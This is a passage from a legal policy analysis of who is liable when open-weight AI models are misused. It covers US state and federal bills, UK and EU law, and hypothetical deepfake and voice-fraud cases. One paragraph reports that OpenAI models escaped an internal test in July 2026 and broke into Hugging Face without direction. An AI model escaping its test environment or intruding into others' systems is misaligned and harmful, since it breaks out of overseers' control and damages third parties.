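| Law | Whom it covers | What it does | How it helps a victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 316, in force since January 2026 | Anyone who developed, modified or used the AI | Stops them from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously | Removes one defence, but creates no new claim |
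| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Requires safety disclosures and reports of critical incidents | May produce evidence; the attorney general seeks the penalties |
| New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027 | Large developers of similar models | Requires safety plans and incident reports within 72 hours | Much the same as SB 53 |

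AB 316 covers people who fine-tune a model as well as its original developer. Both can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, couldn't have foreseen it, or were less to blame than someone else. Those are the arguments that matter most for an open model, so the law may have little practical effect.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act target catastrophic risks from the largest models. Their threshold is about a thousand times the Commission's for a general-purpose model. Stable Diffusion was far below it, and even the estimate for Composer 2 is less than a quarter of it.

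President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for a proposal to replace them with a national standard. An executive order can't override a state law. That takes a federal law passed by Congress or a court ruling that the state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. Companies therefore can't treat the order as permission to ignore state AI laws.

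### The United Kingdom

The EU's new directive doesn't apply in Britain. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable without fault for defective products, but its definition of a product was written for physical things and electricity, and a downloaded model probably doesn't qualify. Most British victims would have to prove negligence.

British criminal law is more specific about child abuse images. Making a realistic one with a computer was already an offence under the Protection of Children Act 1978. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 also makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a program or electronic information "made or adapted" for creating such images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. Ministers bring many parts of the Act into force separately, so liability can depend on the date of the conduct.

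The words "made or adapted" separate a general model from its derivatives. Stable Diffusion 1.5 can produce abuse images, but its developers didn't make it for that purpose, so publishing it wouldn't normally be this offence. Someone who fine-tunes it to produce them has adapted it, and a person who knowingly passes on the altered model could be guilty too. Prosecutors need evidence of what the model was adapted for, which its training images, file names and advertisements could supply, but they don't need to find a picture it has generated.

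### One harmful fine-tune under EU and US law

Suppose a company releases an open image model in January 2027 to attract customers for its paid service. The model has a filter against sexual pictures. A man switches off the filter, fine-tunes the model on photographs of a Berlin teacher, and uploads the result to a hosting site under a meaningless name. A small German company puts this version on a website and charges for it. A customer makes sexual pictures of the teacher and sends them to her colleagues. A doctor diagnoses her with depression, and she can't work for six months.

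The website is probably illegal under the AI Act. Since 2 December 2026, according to ECIJA's *The European Parliament and the Council approve the Digital Omnibus Package*, the Act has banned AI that makes intimate material of identifiable people without their consent, or child abuse material. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the ban on intimate material covers supplying such a system as well as using it. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) indicates that a system can be covered even if its designers had another purpose. The man who made the fine-tune used too little computing power to become the provider of a new general-purpose model. He might also argue that he uploaded only weights, not a complete AI system. The website company can't make either argument about its service.

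The teacher's best product claim is against the website company. It supplied software for money, and anyone injured by a defective product can claim, even if they never used it. Showing that the product worked as intended would not be enough to defend the company, because the directive judges a product by the safety that people can expect or that the law requires. If a court accepts the AI Act's ban as a product safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, it must presume that the product was defective. The teacher's diagnosis brings her harm within the directive, and she can claim her lost wages. The company cannot use the customer's part in causing the harm as a defence.

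The man probably isn't liable under the directive because he wasn't acting commercially. She could sue him under German law for violating her personality rights. She could also sue him for using her photographs under the EU's data protection law, which allows compensation for distress. She has to find him first, and the website company's download records might identify the fine-tune and the account that posted it. A court could order the company to disclose those records if they are relevant to her claim. The host generally isn't liable for storing the file unless it knows that the file is illegal and fails to act quickly, so she should report the file to the host at once.

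Her claim against the original publisher is the most uncertain. The free release was probably commercial because it promoted a paid service. She could argue that a filter anyone can switch off was a defect from the start, or that the publisher consented to the fine-tune through its open licence. The publisher would reply that the danger came from the man's training and the website's decision to sell the result. The directive's preamble also describes foreseeable use as coming from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", which this was not. The publisher would probably win unless it had promoted sexual fine-tunes or ignored a safety requirement that applied to its model.

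If the same thing happened to a teacher in California, she could sue the people most directly involved without proving that a product was defective. California's Civil Code lets people sue anyone who creates and deliberately shares fake sexual images of them, and a 2025 amendment, AB 621, extended this to anyone who knowingly or recklessly helps. She could sue the customer and probably the website company. The man who made the fine-tune would also be a likely defendant, because a model trained on one woman's photographs to produce sexual pictures has an obvious purpose. Another law, AB 316, would prevent all of them from arguing in their defense that the AI acted autonomously.

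Section 230 would probably protect the host if it only stored the model file. The federal Take It Down Act requires many online platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request, but it doesn't cover the model weights that produce them, so a victim could get the images taken down while the model stayed available.

To hold the original publisher liable, she would have to show negligence or a defective design. The publisher's licence disclaimer wouldn't bind her, but she would have to persuade a court that the publisher owed a duty to a stranger and that two other people's deliberate acts didn't break the chain of causation. Her case would be much stronger if the publisher knew that people had used its previous model in the same way and could have made this harder with a practical change to the training data. If the uploaded file had no model card, she would also need an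 ancestry test or the website company's records to show that the publisher's model was involved.

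## What liability rules have been proposed for open release?

Under existing law, the publisher of an open model often has a good defence when a stranger misuses it. Legislators, academics and campaigners have proposed rules that would weaken that defence, and a few that would strengthen it. The proposals differ mainly in who would pay and what a victim would have to prove.

Three versions of the Heron fraud help to compare the proposed rules. In each, a fraudster copies a young woman's voice and tricks her father into sending money.

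1. The fraudster uses Heron exactly as the startup released it.
2. The father's phone company blocks calls that carry Heron's watermark, so the fraudster uses a version that a stranger has fine-tuned to leave it out.
3. A company called Lark has renamed Heron, deleted every mention of its origin and put it on sale as a model trained from scratch. The fraudster uses Lark's version.

Several of the proposals cover only the largest models or disasters on the scale of a hundred deaths, so as written they would not help the father. It is still useful to ask what each rule would do if it covered a voice generator.

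### California's SB 1047

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have regulated models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before releasing such a model, its developer would have had to write a safety plan, test whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and take reasonable care to prevent one. Critical harms included mass deaths from a biological weapon and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did $500 million of damage. The attorney general could have sued developers who broke the rules, but the bill gave victims no new right to sue.

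The developer also had to take reasonable care over derivatives. These included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and fine-tuned copies, unless the new training used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Whoever did that much training became the developer of a new model, with the same duties.

California's limit was fixed at 3 × 10²⁵ operations. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, that was 30% of the original computing, close to the one third that the European Commission uses. For a model trained with 10²⁷ operations, it was only 3%. Even 3% is far more computing than anyone needs to remove a model's safeguards, so the original developer would have kept its duties for nearly all harmful fine-tunes.

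Developers of open models objected strongly to this. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared it to holding the maker of an electric motor liable for a bomb built with it. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, warned that the bill would hurt the universities and small companies that depend on open models. Supporters, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pointed out that the bill required reasonable care, not perfect safety, and covered only companies that could spend $100 million on one model. Wiener had also amended it so that developers had to be able to shut down only the copies of a model they still controlled.

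Supporters and opponents of the bill disagreed mostly about whether a developer can take reasonable care over a model it will no longer control after release. Supporters thought it could, by fine-tuning the model for harmful purposes before release and keeping the weights private if the results were alarming. Opponents replied that no known safeguard reliably survives fine-tuning, so a capable open model could never meet the standard. But a model that can't do much damage without safeguards doesn't need them, so the bill would in effect have banned only open models that were very dangerous once their safeguards were removed. Supporters would probably have said that this was the bill's purpose.

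Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Stable Diffusion 1.x supports his point, since its developers used less than 1/500 of the computing power that the bill set as its threshold. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, called the bill's rules reasonable but argued for strict liability, which makes a developer pay for harm even if it took every precaution.

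### Strict liability for the original developer

Under negligence law, courts may never examine the most important decision about an open model, which is whether to release it. According to another essay from the Institute for Law & AI, courts in car crash cases ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, and treat broader questions as outside their inquiry. The essay predicts that courts will similarly ask whether an AI company used well-established safety techniques, not whether it was reasonable to build the system at all. A court might find that Heron's startup was careful because it added a watermark, and never ask whether it should have published a voice copier whose watermark anyone could remove. A startup facing strict liability would have to consider that question before release.

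Tsalidis (2026) drafted a strict liability bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, for American states to adopt. He works for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and harm such as 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion of property damage. For five years, a developer that releases a model's weights would be liable for all reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any copy or derivative. Victims would have to prove that the model caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless or that the model was defective.

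Five years is a sensible length for the duty. People were still downloading copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 three years after its release, so a one-year limit would have missed most of its use. A permanent duty would be hard to insure.

The bill exempts hosts, deployers, suppliers of datasets and computing, passive investors, and American universities. If it had covered Stable Diffusion, LAION would have been exempt as a dataset supplier, and Stability could have argued that it only supplied computing. The university exemption might not have helped CompVis, because the federal definition that Tsalidis borrows includes only institutions in the United States.

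Less sensibly, the bill makes the developer of a base model jointly liable for models derived from it through distillation as well as fine-tuning. If a Chinese company distilled an OpenAI model without permission, as OpenAI has alleged, and the resulting model caused a catastrophe, OpenAI could be a defendant. The bill would let OpenAI argue that its contribution was too remote, but an explicit exception for unauthorised distillation would be better.

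One argument for making the original developer pay for harm is that it can test the model before release, when testing can still change the outcome. Another is that the person who misuses a model may be untraceable or have no money. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) adds that victims can't prove negligence when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory and out of their reach, and that big developers use contracts to shift liability to smaller firms that can't fix the model.

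The Institute for Law & AI's commentary also answers the objection that strict liability would stifle innovation, arguing that a model that does more good than harm should be profitable to build even if the developer pays for the harm. That is a good argument about companies that sell access to their models, but a poor one about publishers that give theirs away. Suppose an open model brings its users $100 million in benefits, does $10 million of harm and earns its publisher $2 million. Under strict liability, the publisher would lose $8 million by releasing the model, so it wouldn't release it, even though doing so would leave society $90 million better off.

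Opponents of upstream liability also argue that a publisher shouldn't pay for harm caused by changes it can't prevent. Strict liability would frighten universities and volunteers most, because they have no revenue to cover a claim, but exempting them would leave their victims without compensation. Some developers might release their models anonymously or from countries where American judgments are hard to enforce. The move abroad is a serious risk because Chinese companies already publish many of the leading open models, and a rule that only American publishers feared could increase their share.

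### The 2026 dispute over restricting open weights

These arguments became much more urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face without any OpenAI employee directing them. Those models were closed, but safety critics also worried about open models, which are widely thought to be three to six months behind closed ones. According to *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026), the critics worry because people can sometimes remove an open model's guardrails, and because it is almost impossible to trace or destroy every copy once the model is online.

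Axios reported that the Trump administration might ban leading Chinese models, and that the Commerce Department had considered blocking access to Chinese developers' software a year earlier, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter* (2026).

On 24 July, technology companies published an open letter against such a ban. Microsoft organised it and 235 companies have signed (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Nvidia, Amazon and Meta signed early, and OpenAI and Google joined later. The letter argues that open weights encourage competition and give Americans more control over technology they rely on (Microsoft, 2026). It also says that closed models are not inherently safe, since they can fail in ways outsiders can't detect.

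The attack on Hugging Face supported that last point. Hugging Face said it detected the intrusion only by using a Chinese open-weight model, after a closed model had refused to help. But the attack also showed an advantage of closed models, because OpenAI could still shut down its own.

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he would not support a ban on open weights, but wanted the government to test all models above a certain capability level, open or closed, before release. Testing seems better than a ban on Chinese models, which would not remove the copies people already have and would block harmless models along with dangerous ones. Testing happens while the publisher can still keep the weights private, though a foreign publisher could ignore the requirement.

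In September, Senate negotiators were considering a similar draft that would override state AI laws, put a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The power to block a model would be almost useless against open weights unless the government used it before release. A separate bill would promote American open models while publicising the risks of Chinese ones, as The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports.

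### The AI LEAD Act

The Democratic senator Dick Durbin and the Republican Josh Hawley introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) in September 2025. It would let people injured by AI systems of any size sue the developer in federal court. The father could use it, because it covers financial loss. He would have to prove one of the following:

- the developer designed the system carelessly;
- it gave inadequate instructions or warnings;
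- the system failed to match a specific promise about it;
- the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when used or misused in a foreseeable way.

The developer would be strictly liable on the last ground. The father would normally have to identify a reasonable alternative that would have reduced the risk to show that a design was unsafe under the first. He might say that the startup should have kept Heron's weights on its own servers and let people use the model through a website. The bill doesn't settle whether this counts as an "alternative design". If courts decided that it did, almost every open release would risk liability, because a hosted model is nearly always easier to control.

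The bill has no exemption for free software, universities or volunteers. It defines a developer as anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an AI system, and its definition of design includes choosing the training data. The university group and even the volunteers behind Heron's dataset might therefore count as developers.

A deployer, meaning anyone who uses or operates the system, would be liable as a developer if they substantially modified it or intentionally misused it. The original developer would not be strictly liable for harm caused solely by a substantial modification. But a change wouldn't count as substantial if the developer authorised or reasonably anticipated it. An open licence could count as authorising changes made by anyone, which is also a problem with the EU's product liability directive.

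The bill also allows the deployer to be held liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction. Before offering a system in the United States, foreign developers would have to appoint an agent there to receive legal papers. An American company using Kimi K2.5 would then have a strong reason to check whether Moonshot had an agent and enough money to pay a judgment.

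BillTrack50's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) still lists the bill as in committee, but the bill's ideas have spread. The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft that Senator Blackburn's office published, uses the same headings in its liability chapter. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), that draft would also give developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm.

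### Making the modifier or deployer pay

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, has drafted a federal statute that treats whoever fine-tunes a model as the developer of the resulting model. The rule is simple, protects publishers from liability for work they had no part in, and gives modifiers a reason to be careful. But the people who remove safeguards are often anonymous hobbyists, so victims would often have a clear legal claim but be unable to find the person to sue.

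Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill in October 2026 that divides responsibility for hacking by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) according to conduct. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the bill would make both developers and operators civilly and criminally liable. Hawley planned to hold AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

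Recklessness usually means knowingly ignoring a serious risk, so it is harder to prove than negligence. A publisher that had tested its model and honestly thought it safe would probably not be liable. At Hawley's hearing the day before, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. He also warned that some criminal laws require intent, a requirement that fits human defendants better than software.

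In the same month, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would remove obstacles for third parties who want to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The father is a third party in this sense because he never used Heron.

### Shared liability and duties for hosts

In *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, Tsalidis (2026) proposes a different rule for harms short of a catastrophe. Developers, distributors and deployers of a defective model would each be liable if their conduct was a proximate cause of the harm, meaning one close enough for the law to count. The victim could claim the full amount from any liable party, and the court would divide it among them according to what each had contributed, decided and known.

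A developer could avoid liability by proving that someone else substantially altered the model and that the alteration caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning would not count, nor would any change that the developer "knew or should have known the release would enable". By 2026 every publisher of open weights should know that people remove safeguards from them, so this defence would rarely succeed.

The most useful part of the bill may be its rule on records. Developers would have to keep test results, incident reports and logs for at least six years. If a developer failed to produce them, the court could assume the missing records would have counted against it. The rule doesn't cover the identity of the base model or the sources of the training data. Adding those would help victims find the right defendant.

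The definition of a distributor includes companies that host models in the course of business, so Hugging Face could be liable for a defective model on its site. It would be an obvious target because it is easy to find and has more money than most of the people who upload models there. But it can't carefully examine three million repositories, and might respond to that risk by removing everything from small or unknown publishers. Tsalidis's strict liability bill, by contrast, exempts hosts.

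A narrower duty would suit hosts better. A host could become liable only if it failed to act promptly after receiving specific evidence that a model was made for serious abuse. The duty could then require it to remove identical copies, which it can find by their hashes, and to keep the uploader's details in case a court asked for them. A host that ran the model on its own computers would also have to take reasonable care over what the model produced. Past complaints about hosts suggest that such a duty is needed, but it would not cover copies on other sites.

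### The withdrawn European directive

The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 aimed to help victims prove negligence and would have left each country's rules on fault in place. If a victim showed that a defendant had breached a relevant duty of care, that the breach had probably influenced the AI's output, and that the output had led to the damage, the court could have presumed that the breach caused the output. The defendant could have tried to rebut this presumption.

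The directive would also have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems to people who hadn't yet sued anyone, which the Commission intended partly to help victims identify whom to sue. The new product liability rules don't give courts this power. But the directive would have applied it only to systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, such as software for selecting job applicants. Voice copiers and image generators usually aren't in that class, so the directive would have done little for most victims of open models.

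The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialists and Greens asked for new liability rules in a parliamentary debate in October 2026. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted the rules to cover the testing and development of AI as well. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that Europe already had a full rulebook in the AI Act. But the Act regulates companies and doesn't compensate the people they harm, so it doesn't address the Socialists' and Greens' complaint.

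### Safe harbours

The Illinois General Assembly's proposed *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* would create a safe harbour that protects developers of the largest models from liability for critical harms, including 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it before release and publish a summary of its test results. It would lose the protection if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

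The conditions are easy to meet. The developer writes the protocol, and the bill sets no standard for how safe the model must be. A publisher could report alarming test results, release the weights anyway and argue that it had complied, although a court might call that reckless. Only developers who also deploy a model have to describe in the protocol how they will monitor it, so someone who merely publishes weights has less to do. Developers don't have to name a base model or any training data in either document.

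OpenAI supported the Illinois bill in April 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). Two months later, in its proposals for federal regulation, it backed liability for severe harms with "no blanket safe harbor". The two positions are compatible because the bill's protection has conditions, but the second sounds much tougher. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) says that OpenAI stated this as a single principle and left others to turn it into a workable standard.

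Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act comes closer to rewarding developers for disclosing a model's origin. According to VentureBeat, it offers developers immunity from civil suits if they publish key design specifications and a model card that covers training data and evaluation methods. But the immunity applies only when licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use the product, PYMNTS reports. Unlike the father, a doctor can read the card and decide whether to trust the model.

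A safe harbour for open models would be more defensible if it protected publishers only against negligence claims, required them to test the model with its safeguards removed, and ended if they lied about the model's origin. Even then, victims would bear losses that the publisher would otherwise have paid for.

### Insurance and compensation funds

Liability does little if the defendant can't pay. In 2024 the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that developers of dangerous AI should have to carry insurance as well as face strict liability. He was also concerned that some disasters would be too large for any company or insurer to cover, and that a developer has little financial reason to prevent losses beyond the point where it would be bankrupt. He therefore proposed adding punitive damages when smaller accidents reveal the same danger.

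For example, suppose a release creates a one in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, which is an expected loss of $100 million. If the same flaw has a one in ten chance of causing a smaller accident first, a court would have to add $1 billion to the damages for that accident to make the developer bear the full expected loss. A court would struggle to estimate either probability.

Insurers would have difficulty pricing coverage for an open release because the publisher can't tell them who is using the model. They could still offer lower premiums to publishers that test carefully and keep good records. A university or a group of volunteers probably couldn't afford the premium for a powerful model, so compulsory insurance might stop them from releasing one.

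A compensation fund could pay victims directly. American nuclear operators must buy insurance and, after a large accident, contribute to a shared pool. The researcher Cristian Trout has proposed adapting that system for AI. Britain's scheme for victims of hit-and-run drivers may be a closer match for everyday frauds. Motor insurers fund it, so victims can receive compensation even if nobody finds the driver. Large developers and cloud companies could fund a similar scheme for AI. It would need strict limits, because almost any fraud might soon involve an AI model. A flat levy would also give careless publishers no reason to improve.

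### Analysis: the three frauds under each rule

Each rule in the table is assumed to cover both Heron and the father's financial loss. The fraudster is liable in every case if he can be found.

| Rule | Unmodified Heron | Watermark removed | Origin hidden by Lark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence by the original developer | The startup pays if releasing Heron was careless, but its watermark helps its defence | The startup pays only if it should have foreseen the removal and done more | The father may never learn that the startup was involved |
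| Strict liability for the original developer | The startup pays | The startup pays, since the removal was foreseeable | The startup pays if the father can prove the ancestry |
| Liability only for modifiers and deployers | Nobody else pays | The stranger pays, if the father can find him | Lark pays if selling the model makes it a deployer |
| Shared liability | The startup and perhaps the host pay, if Heron was defective | The startup, the stranger and perhaps the host pay | Lark pays, and can seek a share from the startup |
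| Safe harbour for the releaser | The startup is protected if it tested and documented Heron | The startup keeps its protection | Lark may be protected too, unless the rule requires honesty about origin |
| Compensation fund | The fund pays | The fund pays | The fund pays |

The startup's liability for the second fraud depends heavily on what "foreseeable" means. The startup will pay for nearly every altered copy if it is enough that somebody was likely to remove the watermark, but it will almost never pay if it had to foresee this stranger's exact changes.

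It would be fairer to ask what the alteration added. An expert could remove the original model's safeguards in the simplest way and compare the result with the altered version. If both worked equally well for the fraud, the dangerous ability was already in the weights the startup released, and the startup should share the liability. If the stranger had spent weeks training Heron to imitate one woman, he should bear most of the responsibility for that ability. The comparison requires knowing the original model, so it would fail in the third fraud unless someone could discover that the altered version came from Heron.

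### Analysis: treating whoever hides a model's origin as its maker

In product law, a supermarket that sells a kettle under its own brand can be liable as its manufacturer, partly because an injured customer may be unable to find out which factory made it. A similar rule for AI would make anyone who supplies a model and deliberately conceals its origin liable as the maker of the whole model, including for faults it inherited.

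None of the bills above contains this rule. The AI LEAD Act comes closest, since it holds a deployer liable in the developer's place when the developer can't be held to account for the harm. But it does so whether or not anyone hid the developer's identity.

The rule would work well against Lark. The father could sue the company whose name was on the product without paying for an ancestry test, and Lark couldn't defend itself by revealing at trial that the fault was in Heron. Lark would also have a good reason to name Heron from the start.

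Concealment doesn't cause the fraud, however, since the father would have lost the same money if Lark had named Heron on its website. The justification is that Lark made it harder for him to find anyone else to sue, and should not benefit from that. For the same reason, Lark's liability should add to the startup's, not replace it. Otherwise a startup that released a defective model would escape liability because someone else lied about it.

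The rule should apply only to people who knowingly make a false statement about a model's origin or remove a record of it. Many uploaders leave the base-model entry blank because they forget, and some don't know the full history. A company shouldn't be liable for an entire model because it failed to mention a distant ancestor. Cursor's omission of Kimi K2.5 from its launch post would be a borderline case, since Cursor didn't claim to have trained Composer 2 from scratch and named the base within days. Giving companies a short period to correct the record before the rule applies might be reasonable.

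Courts would also need good evidence of concealment. The accusation against Upstage rested on a statistical mistake, and under this rule a similar mistake could expose an innocent company to a large claim. A court could adopt Cisco's rule that statistical similarity alone is not enough, and let the defendant respond with its training records. Trade secrecy would be a weak excuse for a false statement, because a company can decline to describe its training without claiming to have started from random weights.

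The rule would fail if Lark were an anonymous account. A victim would then need to sue the next identifiable business in the chain, such as a company that built Lark's model into an app. That company could avoid liability by promptly naming a supplier the victim could sue, much as distributors can under the EU's product rules. If it had bought the model from someone it couldn't identify, it would have to pay.
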